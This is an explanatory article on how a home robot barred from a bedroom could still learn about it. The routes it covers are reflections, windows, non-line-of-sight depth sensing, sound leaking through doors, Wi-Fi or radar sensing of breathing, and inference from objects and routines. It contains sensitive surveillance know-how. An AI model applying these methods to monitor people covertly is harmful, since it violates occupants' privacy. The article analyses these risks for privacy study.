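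If the software protects the bedroom by deleting everything mapped inside the no-go zone, the basket stays on the map because its recorded position is outside the zone. An outline of the bedroom's contents, flipped back to front, could remain on the map in the same way.

Such errors are common where there is a lot of glass. Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger (2024), in *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization*, show an indoor map of 6,335,959 points in which 696,138, or 11%, are reflections from windows or a mirror. Their software finds the reflecting surfaces, combines sightings from many scans into one map of those surfaces, and uses it to identify which points are reflections. In three sets of indoor recordings, it removed 88% to 97% of the reflections, while an earlier method that handled each scan separately removed 66% to 80%.

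Software can also use reflections. A reflected object appears as far behind the mirror as it is in front of it, so the software can flip the points back to their true positions. Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger tried this with a robot at the entrance to a room, facing a reflective surface on the opposite wall, and the robot mapped a wall it could not see directly. *Mapping with Reflection* (2019) describes an earlier version of the idea that uses window panes. In the bedroom example, flipping the points would put the basket back in the no-go zone on the map, where a filter could delete it. Without a filter, the robot would have a more accurate map of the forbidden room.

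A cheap depth sensor might never record the basket, because the path via the mirror is about 8.5 m each way. The robot's colour camera would still capture the reflection.

Amazon warns that floor-to-ceiling windows and mirrors can interfere with Astro's navigation, and suggests drawing out-of-bounds zones around them. The reflections are still visible to Astro from outside these zones.

### Windows

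In an L-shaped home, the living room may look across a courtyard into the bedroom. Suppose the bedroom window is 1.2 m wide and the robot's camera is 8 m away from it. Seen from above, the visible wedge covers 6 square metres, or 38% of the room. If the sill is at 0.9 m and the camera is at 1.5 m on the same storey, the sill hides everything below 0.6 m, even at the back wall. The robot could see someone getting dressed but would probably miss most of a person lying in bed. A robot vacuum's camera is too low to see over the sill of the living-room window.

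From one storey higher, the camera looks down into the bedroom. If it is 4.5 m above the bedroom floor, its line of sight over the windowsill reaches the floor 2 m inside, and it can see 3.3 square metres of floor and any bed there.

If the bedroom opens onto a shared balcony through a glass door 1.2 m wide, a robot 1 m outside the door sees 12.7 square metres, or 80% of the room. This is more than it sees from the same distance in the corridor, because the glass door is wider. An owner who draws a no-go zone over the bedroom may not think to include the balcony, and shutting the glass door does not block the view.

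At night, a lit room is easier to see into from outside, and its window also acts as a mirror for a camera indoors. A single pane reflects roughly 8% of the light that strikes it head-on. By day, much brighter light from outside hides this reflection. After dark, a robot in the corridor would see the same extra floor in an uncurtained window 1 m wide in the bedroom's back wall as it would in the mirror, only more faintly. Closing the curtains blocks both the view from outside and the reflection.

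A LiDAR beam aimed at a window can return the distance to the glass, to an object reflected in it or to something on the other side. Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger recommend discarding whatever lies behind the glass, because indoor navigation doesn't need it. The method in *Mapping with Reflection* keeps real objects behind a window. If a robot on the balcony can see into a forbidden bedroom, an engineer's choice between these methods, made to get cleaner maps, could determine whether the robot stores what it sees there.

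### Shiny objects and blank walls

Almost any shiny surface reflects some of its surroundings, though the reflection is usually distorted. *Seeing the World in a Bag of Chips* (Park, Holynski and Seitz, 2020) recorded shiny objects with a hand-held colour and depth camera and reconstructed the surrounding room from the reflections alone. The reconstructions show the room's layout, people, and buildings and trees outside the window. *NeRRF* (2023) reports a similar reconstruction from the reflection on a ball, with the rest of the image masked out.

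A robot in the corridor would find such reflections much harder to use. A vase 10 cm wide at the back of the bedroom covers about 19 pixels of the image's 1,920-pixel width, and the reflection of the whole room has to fit inside them. Eyes also reflect their surroundings, but the coloured part of an eye is only about 12 mm wide and would cover two pixels. These reflections are more likely to matter in close-up pictures than in pictures taken through the door.

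A matt wall can also carry some information about a room. In *What You Can Learn by Staring at a Blank Wall*, Sharma, Aittala and colleagues (2021) stood a camera outside a room and filmed a wall inside it while people moved around out of the camera's view. People moving in a lit room block some of the light heading for the wall and reflect some onto it. The resulting changes in the wall's brightness are invisible to the eye. They were often less than 1% of a pixel's maximum brightness, and the camera's noise was roughly 3 to 3,000 times as strong.

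The researchers averaged away most of the noise, then trained neural networks on recordings from 20 places and tested the networks in five new ones. Given 17 seconds of video, the networks were 94.4% accurate at telling whether zero, one or two people were moving. They were 93.7% accurate at distinguishing between walking, jumping, crouching, waving and no activity. With clips of about four seconds, accuracy at counting people fell to 79.4%.

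For the 17-second result, the recordings were split equally between the three counts, so the uncertainty beforehand was log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The 94.4% accuracy means that at least 1.2 of those bits leaked, however the errors were distributed.

But the method detects movement, so it cannot distinguish a person who keeps still from an empty room. A home robot could not use it to check whether someone is asleep in the bedroom, though it might detect that they have got up. Sharma and colleagues also found that it works poorly in dim light, with a flickering television, when people's clothes match the background, and when two people move in step. The signal weakens quickly with distance from the wall. In their simplified model, doubling the distance cuts the signal's power to a sixteenth.

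The people in the experiment were 2 to 5 m from the wall, distances that would fit in the example bedroom. The recordings came from places such as offices, conference rooms and lounges. A live version of the system needed about ten seconds to learn what the wall normally looked like. A robot would have to park outside the door and keep its camera still, which a household might notice.

### What cheap depth sensors can pick up

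Newer experiments use depth sensors of the kind found in phones and robots. The sensor sends a pulse of light to a wall and times its return. A little of the light bounces from the wall to objects around the corner, back to the wall and then to the sensor. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an object 1 m from the wall produces a faint echo nearly 7 nanoseconds after the main one. The sensor records this echo, although consumer devices normally reduce the timings to a single distance per pixel.

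In *DENALI*, Behari, Rivero and colleagues (2026) tested how much information these echoes contain, using a sensor that costs about $10 and has only three by three pixels. They placed 30 printed shapes, each in two sizes, at 100 hidden positions and trained neural networks on the recordings. The best network located the hidden object with a typical error of 4.6 cm and told the two sizes apart 95% of the time. It named the right shape 39% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing.

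The conditions were deliberately favourable. Tape on the objects reflected light straight back towards its source, and the sensor, table and wall stayed in place. Behari and colleagues also recorded each arrangement several times and split the recordings at random between training and testing, so for almost every test recording, the training data included the same object in the same position. The figures above exclude their separate tests of new positions, new shapes and materials without the tape.

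Range is another obstacle in a home. The experiments used the sensor's short-range mode, which reaches about 1.5 m. Its long-range mode reaches about 5 m, which is just the distance from a robot 1 m outside the bedroom to the back wall, with no range left for the detour to a hidden object.

In *Imaging Hidden Objects with Consumer LiDAR via Motion Induced Sampling*, Somasundaram, Young and colleagues (2026) used a smartphone-grade sensor with about 100 pixels and combined many weak readings taken while the sensor or the hidden object moved. They reconstructed the shape of a stationary hidden object and tracked one or two moving ones, including a person's hands. They could also locate the sensor by using a hidden object as a landmark. All of this ran in real time on hardware that costs less than $100.

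The method works only if two of three things are known in advance: the object's shape, its motion and the sensor's position. A home robot's position is usually known, so it could work out the shape of a still object or track a moving object whose shape is known. With an unfamiliar person walking about the bedroom, both shape and motion would be unknown. Most of the tests used strongly reflective objects. Ordinary matt objects worked less well, and doubling a matt object's distance from the wall cuts its echo to a sixteenth, compared with a quarter for a reflective one.

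Neither group tested a robot outside a bedroom, and their results don't suggest that a robot vacuum on sale today can see around the door frame. The greater privacy concern is that engineers have ordinary reasons to want this ability. Somasundaram and colleagues suggest that a Roomba could use objects outside its view to track its position in a bare room, and that warehouse robots could avoid collisions around corners. A maker that adopted the idea would have to use echoes that devices now discard, some of which could come from the bedroom.

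### Guessing the rest of the room

A robot can also use experience to fill in parts of a room it can't see, just as a visitor who sees the foot of a bed assumes there is a pillow at the head. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built a system that does this for floor maps. It uses one colour and depth image to estimate whether something is standing in each 2.5 cm square in front of the robot, including squares behind furniture or around a corner. They trained it on 3D scans of real buildings, which showed which squares were actually occupied.

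Each predicted map's score was the area where it agreed with the true map, divided by the area that either map covered. The average score for free and occupied floor was 56.5%, compared with 19.3% for a map that included only what the depth camera could see. Calling every square free would have scored 15.1%. In one test image, the system correctly predicted a corridor and another room off to the left.

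They also changed the reward for exploring. The new reward resembles the one for newly mapped area, but it rises with the number of squares the map gets right, so a correct guess counts as much as an observation. In the bedroom example, a robot 1 m outside the door could earn up to 64 points for the whole room instead of 38 for the part it sees. Computing this reward requires the true floor plan, so the robot can receive it only in training.

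Training like this could either help or harm a household's privacy. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that the robot learns not to waste time on places it can guess, such as the floor behind a table, and to visit places that are harder to predict. It might therefore look once into an ordinary bedroom but several times into an unusual one. In simulated homes larger than 36 square metres, with realistic errors in movement and position, the robot correctly mapped 50 square metres in 500 steps, compared with 39 for a similar robot that mapped only what it saw.

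Guesses can also be wrong. One simulated robot got stuck in part of a house because it predicted that a narrow corridor to another room was blocked. A wrong guess about a bedroom could mislead anyone who reads the map, unless the software marks which parts the robot has seen.

Later systems, such as Bigazzi's mapper and the language model in *Active Semantic Perception*, make similar guesses. They predict rooms and furniture, which may seem less sensitive than people.

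How much such a guess leaks depends on where it comes from. A guess that the bedroom contains a bed, based only on the fact that most bedrooms do, reveals nothing about this household. If the robot sees one corner of the bed through the door and infers that it is a double, that may reveal something about who sleeps there. Blacking out the bed in the stored image would not remove that information if the map still shows a double bed.

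## What can a robot learn through a closed door, by sound or radio?

Shutting an opaque bedroom door blocks the robot's camera but only muffles the sound reaching its microphones. Sound makes the door vibrate, and the vibrating door moves the air on the other side. Sound also travels through the gaps around the door and through the walls, floor, pipes and air ducts.

### How much sound gets through

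Engineers measure the reduction in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a tenfold drop in sound power, so a door with a loss of 30 dB passes a thousandth of the power that strikes it. To test a door, they mount it in an opening between two rooms, play sound in one room and measure the level in both. The National Bureau of Standards' *Sound Insulation of Wall, Floor, and Door Constructions*, a US government report from 1964, gives the formula

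loss = *L*₁ − *L*₂ + 10 log₁₀ (*S*/*A*),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the average levels in the noisy and the quiet room, *S* is the area of the door, and *A* is the sound absorption in the quiet room, expressed as an area of perfectly absorbing surface. The last term is needed because the same sound is louder in a bare room than in one full of soft furnishings.

Builders usually quote a single rating, the sound transmission class (STC), which compares the sound reduction at different pitches with a standard curve. The curve requires 20 dB less reduction at 125 Hz, a low hum, than at 1,400 Hz and above, so a door rated STC 30 may reduce a low hum by only about 10 dB.

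Published sound ratings for ordinary doors vary. *Understanding Sound Ratings*, from the door maker TruStile, puts a typical hollow-core door at STC 20 to 25, while *Door Flanking in Demising Walls*, from the soundproofing firm Commercial Acoustics, gives 24 to 32. Commercial Acoustics gives 32 to 36 for a solid-core door, but according to iDigHardware's *stc doors in the wild* (2026), even a perfectly sealed one only reaches the high 20s. The National Bureau of Standards rated a solid wooden door with rubber seals at 30, but warned that it had used fewer test pitches than usual.

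Walls block more sound than doors. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development's *Sound Transmission Class Guidance* rates a common interior wall, half-inch plasterboard on wooden studs, at 34 to 36, or 37 to 40 with a sound-absorbing blanket inside. The table lists these barriers alongside TruStile's descriptions of what a person can hear.

| STC | Typical barrier | What comes through |
|---|---|---|
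| 20–25 | Hollow-core door | Even low speech is audible |
| 25–30 | Sealed solid-core door | Normal speech is easy to understand |
| 30–35 | Solid-core door, by the higher estimates | Loud speech is fairly easy to understand |
| 35–40 | Plasterboard wall in a house | Loud speech is audible but hardly intelligible |
| 40–50 | Wall in a commercial building | Loud speech is faint |

More sound usually passes through a closed door than through the wall around it. Suppose the bedroom's corridor wall is 4 m long and 2.5 m high, with a loss of 35 dB, and contains a hollow-core door 0.8 m wide and 2 m high, with a loss of 22 dB. The door takes up 16% of the area but lets in 79% of the sound that gets through, and the combined loss is 29 dB. With the door open, the combined loss would be about 8 dB. Closing the door therefore reduces the sound by about 21 dB, while the camera goes from seeing 60%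 of the floor to seeing none of it.

A better door blocks more sound only if it fits tightly. A solid door with a loss of 30 dB would raise the combined figure to about 34 dB, but a 1 cm gap underneath would pass about five times as much sound as the door and bring the figure back to 29 dB. For ratings above 30, the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Soundproof Doors* recommends a purpose-built unit with its own frame and seals.

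Commercial Acoustics reports a field test in which the sound level was 69.8 dB at the base of a door and 60.8 dB at the wall. The 9 dB difference means the sound power was about eight times greater at the base of the door. A microphone on a robot vacuum would be close to the floor, where the leak was.

How much of this is useful depends on background noise. A conversation at 60 dB in the example bedroom would reach the corridor at roughly 31 dB, close to the background level in a quiet home at night. A dishwasher producing 45 dB in the corridor would drown out most of it. An article on office design in Acoustics Today (2020) estimates that a typical enclosed room needs about 40 dB of background sound for speech inside to be confidential.

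A robot may do better than the listener in the table. Combining the signals from four microphones, the number on 1X's NEO, can improve the ratio of speech to noise by up to 6 dB if the noise differs at each microphone, which is roughly the difference between one row of the table and the next. A robot can also wait outside the door for hours, and it might have a reason to do so if its novelty reward includes sound.

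### Words, people, activities and the room itself

A closed door can make speech hard to understand while the voices are still easy to hear. Consonants such as "s" and "f" depend on high pitches, and the solid door tested by the National Bureau of Standards reduced sound by 41 dB at 4,000 Hz, compared with 31 dB at 125 Hz. The Steel Door Institute's *The Benefits of STC Rated Doors* describes normal speech at STC 30 to 34 as possibly audible but difficult to understand.

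A murmur through the door may reveal who is in the room. The basic pitch of an adult's voice is roughly 80 to 250 Hz, in the range where doors tend to block sound least. In a household of four where each person is equally likely to be speaking, recognising the voice reveals 2 bits of information, and narrowing it down to two people reveals 1. An unfamiliar voice could come from a visitor or from a phone on loudspeaker. Silence doesn't show that the room is empty, because a sleeping person may make no sound that reaches the corridor.

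A robot can often tell what people are doing more easily than what they are saying. Footsteps shake the floor, and the vibration can reach a robot elsewhere in the house however well the door blocks sound. The noise of running water can travel along the pipes, and it spreads further if they are fixed rigidly to the structure. Walls and doors are poor at blocking the low hum of washing machines and fans. HUD compares heating and cooling ducts to "speaking tubes" because they carry noise from room to room.

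These sounds can be as private as a conversation. A night of coughing or the hum of a breathing machine could reveal an illness. Since a toilet flush is loud and distinctive, a robot in the hallway could count how often someone gets up to use it at night.

The shape of the room is usually the least sensitive of the four, because a robot with a no-go zone over the bedroom already has the room on its map. If the owner kept the room off the map, sound might help the robot fill it in.

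### Mapping rooms by sound

Purushwalkam, Amengual Gari and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-Visual Floorplan Reconstruction*, tested whether sound could improve a floor plan made from a short video. Sound can help because echoes carry information about walls outside the picture, and a dog barking in the distance means there is open space where the dog is. The type of sound also suggests the type of room, such as a bathroom if a shower is running.

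The study used 3D scans of 85 real buildings, most of them large homes, and kept 15 for testing. It simulated the sound, including how it passed through walls. A virtual camera and a microphone that recorded which direction sounds came from moved along a short path, and a neural network combined the images and sounds into a map of which areas were inside the building and which were walls or outdoors.

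In the active setting, the device played a rising tone at each stop, covering the whole range of human hearing, and recorded the echoes. In the passive setting, it only listened to everyday sounds that the simulator placed in suitable rooms, such as an alarm clock in a bedroom or a toilet flushing in a bathroom. One version had a single nearby source, and another had a source in every room, all playing at once.

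After four stops, the camera had seen about 26% of the area, and the active system mapped the area with 66.5% accuracy. That is less impressive than it may seem, because the scoring weighted inside areas and everything else equally, so a map that marked everything as inside would have scored 50%. The camera alone reached 64.2%, and sound alone 63.1%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' system, which guesses hidden floor from colour and depth images, scored 58.5% on the same test.

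The "whole area" in these results is also smaller than a whole home. It covers only the area around the path, at most 134 square metres for the longest paths. Purushwalkam and colleagues note that accuracy was lower when they scored entire houses.

Listening passively worked almost as well as playing a tone, with 66.2% accuracy for one nearby source and 65.5% for a source in every room. A household would notice a tone played outside the bathroom but would have no sign that a robot was only listening.

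The passive method can work without knowing the original sound. If *c* is that sound and *ω* describes how the building changes it on the way to the microphone, the recording *a* satisfies

*F*(*a*) = *F*(*c*) *F*(*ω*),

where *F* splits a sound into its frequencies. Dividing the recordings from two positions removes *c*:

*F*(*a*₁) / *F*(*a*₂) = *F*(*ω*₁) / *F*(*ω*₂).

If a robot records a sound at two positions and divides one recording by the other, the source sound cancels out, leaving a ratio that depends only on the building and the two positions. This ratio changes a lot when the robot drives past the door of a room with a sound source inside, which reveals the opening. The calculation assumes that the sound stays the same between the two recordings, which is reasonable for an extractor fan but not for a conversation. The network does not explicitly do this division, but training it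 on recordings from four stops instead of one raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 66.5%.

The same system also labelled rooms by type, and did best when it had both images and sounds. It could give a room's type and rough position but not its exact outline, and it often confused bedrooms with bathrooms. Labelling was easier in the test than it would be in many homes, because each sound belonged to only one type of room. For example, a ringing telephone always meant a living room, but many people keep their phones by the bed.

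A network that labels a bathroom by the sound of its flush is detecting a sign that someone has just used the toilet. Even if an engineer wants only the room label, the recording also contains the activity and its time.

### Finding a silent person from echoes

Even someone who makes no noise changes the sound in a room, because their body absorbs and reflects some of it. Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *SOUNDCAM*, measured this with real recordings in a soundproofed laboratory room, a conference room and the living room of a house. They put a loudspeaker in a corner and ten microphones around the edges, all inside the room with the person. One volunteer at a time stood still and silent in many positions while the loudspeaker played a rising tone or music.

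With the tone, telling whether someone was in the room was so easy that the researchers did not test it formally. With music, the system was right 98% to 100% of the time if it had a synchronised copy of what was playing, even with one microphone. Without a copy, its accuracy was 55% with one microphone and 75% with ten, according to the table of results, though the ten-microphone figure is 67% in the text. In silence, the best method did no better than guessing.

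The recordings with and without a person were equally common, so each could leak at most 1 bit about whether someone was there. If errors were equally likely in both kinds of recording, 99% accuracy would leak 0.92 bits, 75% would leak 0.19, and 55% would leak less than 0.01.

The echoes could also be used to identify and locate people. With the tone, the best network picked the right person out of five 82% of the time using ten microphones and 64% using one. Its average error in locating a person in the real living room was 28 cm with ten microphones and 42 cm with one. With music, the average errors were 26 cm and 82 cm.

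Small changes to the room made the system much less accurate. After Wang and colleagues put fabric panels in the laboratory room, a network trained without the panels was off by at least a metre on average. People move chairs and leave wardrobe doors open in a bedroom every day, so such a system would need frequent retraining or a more robust method.

*EchoScan* (Yeon, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) used echoes to map the room itself. The device, also inside the room, resembled a smart speaker, with six microphones around a loudspeaker. All the echoes were simulated. The time the first echo takes to return from a wall gives the wall's distance, since sound travels about 34 cm in a thousandth of a second. Later echoes, which have bounced off several walls, carry information about parts of the room that are around a corner from the device.

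For simple room shapes, the predicted and true rooms overlapped by 96% on average. The figure was 92% for T-shaped rooms with some walls out of sight, and between 73% and 95% for layouts taken from real buildings. The rooms in these tests were empty. In a separate trial with furniture, chairs and low tables had little effect on the floor plan, but the system treated a tall bookshelf as a wall.

The T-shaped rooms are somewhat like a corridor with an open bedroom door, so a robot using this method might map part of the bedroom without facing it. The same can't be assumed for a closed door, because Yeon and colleagues list sound passing through walls and partitions among the things their simulation handles poorly.

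A robot in the corridor would have to send its tone through the closed door and pick up an echo coming back through it. In the example bedroom, the sound would lose 29 dB on each crossing, leaving less than two millionths of its power after both, before counting what the room absorbs. A sound made inside the bedroom crosses the door only once, so listening to the household through a closed door is much more promising for a robot than producing its own echoes.

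A smart speaker in the bedroom would weaken this limit. If it were playing music and the robot's software had a synchronised copy, the robot's task would be closer to the easy version of SoundCam, with the loudspeaker inside the room and only the microphone outside. That experiment did not include a test through a door. However, a company that sells both devices could already have the music, and Wang and colleagues warn of covert surveillance.

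These studies date from 2020 and 2023. Newer networks may extract more from the same recordings, but they cannot recover a sound that the door and background noise have completely masked. Removing a robot's microphones may not stop it from detecting sound, because researchers have shown that some sensors not meant as microphones can pick it up.

### Radio waves

Plasterboard and wood weaken Wi-Fi signals by only a few decibels, which is why one router can serve several rooms. People reflect radio waves, so a receiver in the corridor can pick up a signal that has passed through the wall, bounced off someone in the bedroom and come back.

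Movement changes the length of that path. If a person's chest moves by a distance *d* towards a radar sensor, the phase of the returning wave, meaning its position in its cycle, shifts by

4π*d*/*λ*,

where *λ* is the wavelength. At 5 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is 6 cm. A chest that rises 5 mm with each breath shifts the phase by 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. This makes radio well suited to finding a sleeper who is silent and almost still, whom a microphone in the corridor would probably miss.

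The receiver also has to distinguish the sleeper from everything else that moves. Radar can separate two reflections if their distances differ by at least *c*/(2*B*), where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the range of frequencies it uses. For a Wi-Fi channel 80 MHz wide, that minimum is about 1.9 m, so reflections from someone in bed may blend with those from someone walking along the landing. An ultra-wideband sensor, which uses at least 500 MHz, can separate reflections 30 cm apart.

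Radio sensing depends heavily on conditions in the home. Metal reflects radio waves, so foil-backed insulation can shield a room, and thick concrete weakens the signal far more than plasterboard does. Moving pets, fans and people in neighbouring rooms also disturb the signal. Driving the robot changes every signal path at once, so the simplest way to detect breathing would be to park it and wait.

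Schulz, Herstad and Holone (2018), in *Privacy at Home*, consider a robot with an ultra-wideband sensor that looks after an older person living alone. They say such sensors can detect breathing or heartbeat from several metres away, including through walls, but do not report how often the readings are right. Wang and colleagues cite earlier systems that tracked people by radio or Wi-Fi without a clear line of sight, and note that these needed special equipment uncommon in homes.

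Neither Amazon nor 1X mentions a radar for finding people among the sensors on Astro or NEO. But a robot on the home's Wi-Fi network has a radio, and it could sense people with that radio only if, among other things, the Wi-Fi chip passes its detailed signal measurements to the robot's software. If the chip doesn't, the manufacturer might be able to change that with an update, without adding any part an owner could see.

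People usually protect their privacy from a robot as they would from another person, by going into another room and closing the door. Schulz and colleagues call this walking away from the robot, and they argue that it doesn't work if the robot has a sensor that works through walls. The person may not know that the robot can still sense them. They cite an earlier study in which people did not realise that a robot could see behind itself, and people are even less likely to guess that one can sense through a wall.

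They propose using the sensor only when the robot cannot find the person by other means, which limits how often it looks through the wall. A light or sound would show when the sensor is on, and the robot would leave once it had found the person. But a person enjoying an hour alone is also hard to find, so the robot needs some way to tell this apart from an emergency.

### Hearing a fall in the bathroom

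For some households, the robot's ability to hear through a closed door is a reason to buy it. An older person who falls in the bathroom may be unable to reach a phone or open the door. A shout would get through a hollow-core door, and the thud of the fall might travel through the floor. The robot described by Schulz and colleagues can call for help, though it is not strong enough to lift anyone. If the owner switches off its microphones for privacy, the household loses this safeguard while they are off.

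Schulz and colleagues suggest a kind of snooze that turns the sensors back on after a set time. A short snooze provides little privacy, but during a long one someone could fall and lie on the floor for hours. The researchers report that some of the older people they talked to accepted that they needed help and were willing to have some monitoring in return.

How much this intrudes on privacy depends largely on false alarms. Suppose a bathroom produces 20 loud noises a day, such as a dropped shampoo bottle or a slammed toilet lid, and the robot mistakes 1% of them for a fall. That makes 73 false alarms a year, compared with perhaps one real fall. If each false alarm opened a live audio link to a relative or a remote operator, someone would listen in on the bathroom more than once a week when nobody had fallen.

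The robot could instead go to the door and ask whether everything is all right. Most false alarms would end with an irritated answer, and nobody outside the home would hear about them. If nobody answered, the robot would have a much stronger reason to call someone.

Silence is the hardest case for a microphone, because a person who has fainted may sound the same as one who is reading in the bath. A radio sensor could detect breathing, but both people would be breathing. A thermal camera inside the bathroom could show that someone is lying on the floor without showing their face, and Schulz and colleagues mention such a system for toilets. It would put a sensor in the room the robot is not allowed to enter. A resident who has fallen before may accept that, but guests who use the same bathroom may not know the sensor is there.

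## What do moved objects and daily routines reveal about an unseen room?

Someone who goes into the bedroom leaves signs in the rest of the home, such as shoes by the front door and a used bowl in the sink. A robot that obeys its no-go zone can see these signs from the rooms it may enter and work out what is probably happening in the bedroom, without receiving any light, sound or radio signal from it.

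### Shoes, a coat and a dirty bowl

Suppose a woman lives alone with a robot. The robot has found nobody in the other rooms, so she is either in the bedroom or out, and at first the two are equally likely. It then sees her shoes by the door, her coat on its hook and a recently used bowl in the kitchen. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Clue | Chance if she is in | Chance if she is out | Ratio |
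|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes by the door | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Coat on its hook | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Recently used crockery | 50% | 10% | 5 |

The ratio measures how strongly a clue favours "in". By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its starting odds by the ratio for each clue:

1 × 4.5 × 3 × 5 = 67.5.

Odds of 67.5 to 1 are a probability of 98.5%. The robot's uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.11.

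The absence of a clue is also informative. If the shoes and coat are gone and there is no used crockery, the odds are about 100 to 1 that she is out. Averaged over all eight combinations of the three clues, the leakage is 0.61 bits, a little more than the strip of light under the door leaked in the earlier example.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent once it is known whether she is in. Her shoes and coat probably aren't, because on a warm day she might go out in sandals and leave both behind. Suppose that when she is out but her shoes are by the door, the chance that her coat is there too is 60% instead of 30%. The coat's ratio then drops to 1.5, the odds drop to about 34 to 1, and the remaining uncertainty rises to 0.19 bits. If the shoes and coat always went together, the coat would add no information, and the odds would stay at 22.5 to 1.

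The robot can be even less certain if an innocent explanation fits every clue. Suppose that 4% of the times she is out, she is only visiting a neighbour in her slippers and has left everything as it would be if she were in bed. The three clues then give odds of about 18 to 1 that she is in bed. More clues of the same kind could never raise the odds above 25 to 1, because they would fit a visit to the neighbour as well as they fit her being in bed.

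A robot could learn the real probability that the resident is in the bedroom, given what the hall looks like, without looking inside. When she comes out of the bedroom at eight, the robot can record that she was probably in there at half past seven, along with what the hall looked like then. If she comes in through the front door instead, it can record that she probably wasn't in the bedroom. In a larger household, a robot that has learned who owns which objects, as COOL does, could also infer who is in there.

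### Reconstructing what someone did

People often make similar inferences. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) describes an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a mobile phone on it. A visitor might guess that the receptionist is restless, has little to do and will be back soon. The researchers propose that people reach such conclusions by reconstructing what the absent person did, and they built a model that works this way.

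In the model, someone enters a room through a door *d*, walks to a goal *g* and drops some cookie crumbs on the way. To find the probability of the crumbs for a given door and goal, the model adds up all the paths *t* the person might have taken:

*P*(crumbs | *d*, *g*) = Σₜ *P*(crumbs | *t*) *P*(*t* | *d*, *g*).

The first factor is 1 divided by the length of the path if the path passes over the crumbs, since the person could have dropped them anywhere along the way, and 0 if it doesn't. The second factor is higher for efficient paths, on the assumption that people don't take detours for no reason.

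Suppose someone took a biscuit from the kitchen to the bedroom, the study or the bathroom, each equally likely, and dropped crumbs at one random step on the way. The robot finds the crumbs at a spot in the hallway that is on both the 10-step route to the bedroom and the 5-step route to the study, but not on the route to the bathroom. The chance of crumbs falling there is 1/10 if the person went to the bedroom, 1/5 if they went to the study and 0 if they went to the bathroom. The probability is therefore one third for the bedroom and two thirds for the study. If the crumbs were on the bedroom route beyond the study door, the person could only have gone to the bedroom.

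The researchers showed 40 people 23 diagrams of small rooms with crumbs on the floor and asked where the person who left them had come from and was going. The average answers correlated at 0.94 with the model's. A simpler model, based on features such as the distance from the crumbs to the doors and goals, reached 0.49. When 40 participants drew the path they thought the person had taken, their paths also largely matched the model's.

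In another experiment, 40 participants saw diagrams of a room with two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been there. Their judgments correlated with the model's predictions at 0.76, but the experiment used only 15 diagrams, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.43 to 0.91.

These correlations measure how closely people's inferences matched the model's, not whether either was right about a real person. Lopez-Brau and colleagues also told participants that everyone walks directly to one goal. At home, people wander and turn back for things they forgot, so crumbs in a real hallway would reveal less.

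### Preferences in the state of a room

A robot can also learn what people want from the state of their home. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet looks untrodden, people must have been avoiding it, and the robot can infer that it should too, even though it never saw anyone walk around it.

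Shah and colleagues call their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. For each set of preferences a person might have, it works through what someone with those preferences could have done and calculates how likely those actions were to leave the room as it is now. The calculation resembles the one for the crumbs, with preferences in place of doors and goals.

An earlier algorithm, tested in simple simulated environments, considered every possible past, which is impractical in more complicated ones. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to work backwards from the present. In a physics simulator, their method could reproduce a particular skill from a single snapshot of an expert performing it.

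This kind of inference could protect privacy. If people always close the bedroom door behind them, a robot might conclude that they want to be left alone, even if nobody has drawn a no-go zone. But it could also reveal things people would rather keep private. A folded duvet on the sofa every morning suggests that one member of a couple no longer sleeps in the bedroom.

### Learning a routine from objects

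A robot that stays in the house can also learn how such clues change over the day. Researchers already build systems that do this to make robots more helpful. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, Patel and Chernova (2022) want a robot to put out the cereal before breakfast and clear it away afterwards without being asked. They note that watching a person all day may be impractical, so their model tracks objects instead and doesn't need to recognise what the person is doing.

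The researchers found no existing dataset that tracked household objects over weeks, so they created one, called HOMER. They asked 21 online workers at what hours of a typical day they were likely to do each of 22 activities, including showering, taking medication, socialising, and leaving and returning home. Another 23 participants provided step-by-step scripts for the activities. A simulator combined the hours and scripts into 60 days of activity in each of five households, set in a four-room flat with 108 objects.

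The model receives the time of day and a list of where every object is, and predicts where the objects will be ten minutes later. Feeding each prediction back in lets it look further ahead. Patel and Chernova trained it on 50 days from each household and tested it on the other ten. These are the results for predictions half an hour ahead:

| Method | Used objects predicted correctly | Sent to the wrong place | Movement missed | Unused objects moved by mistake |
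|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Chernova's model | 40.5% | 3.8% | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| FreMEn, which relies on time patterns | 29.4% | 15.3% | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Static Semantic, which relies on usual places | 23.0% | 16.2% | 60.8% | 8.9% |

The model missed more than half of the movements, but was seldom wrong when it predicted one. It relied heavily on daily cycles. When Patel and Chernova gave it the time as a plain number of minutes, the share of correct predictions fell to 24.8%. It outperformed both alternatives after only five days of observation, and training it first on the other four households improved its early predictions. A manufacturer with data from many homes might therefore need very little time to learn the routine of a new home.

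A follow-up, *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023), made the simulated households more realistic. People now sometimes had oatmeal instead of cereal, and the activities included going to sleep, getting out of bed and taking a nap. The new model, SLaTe-PRO, also uses what happened earlier in the day. For example, someone who had breakfast a few hours ago is unlikely to have it again.

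The earlier model had an F1 score of 0.43, where 1 means predicting every movement with no false predictions. SLaTe-PRO scored 0.52 with the same information and 0.57 when it also received labels for the person's activities. Letting the robot ask the person questions raised the score to 0.60.

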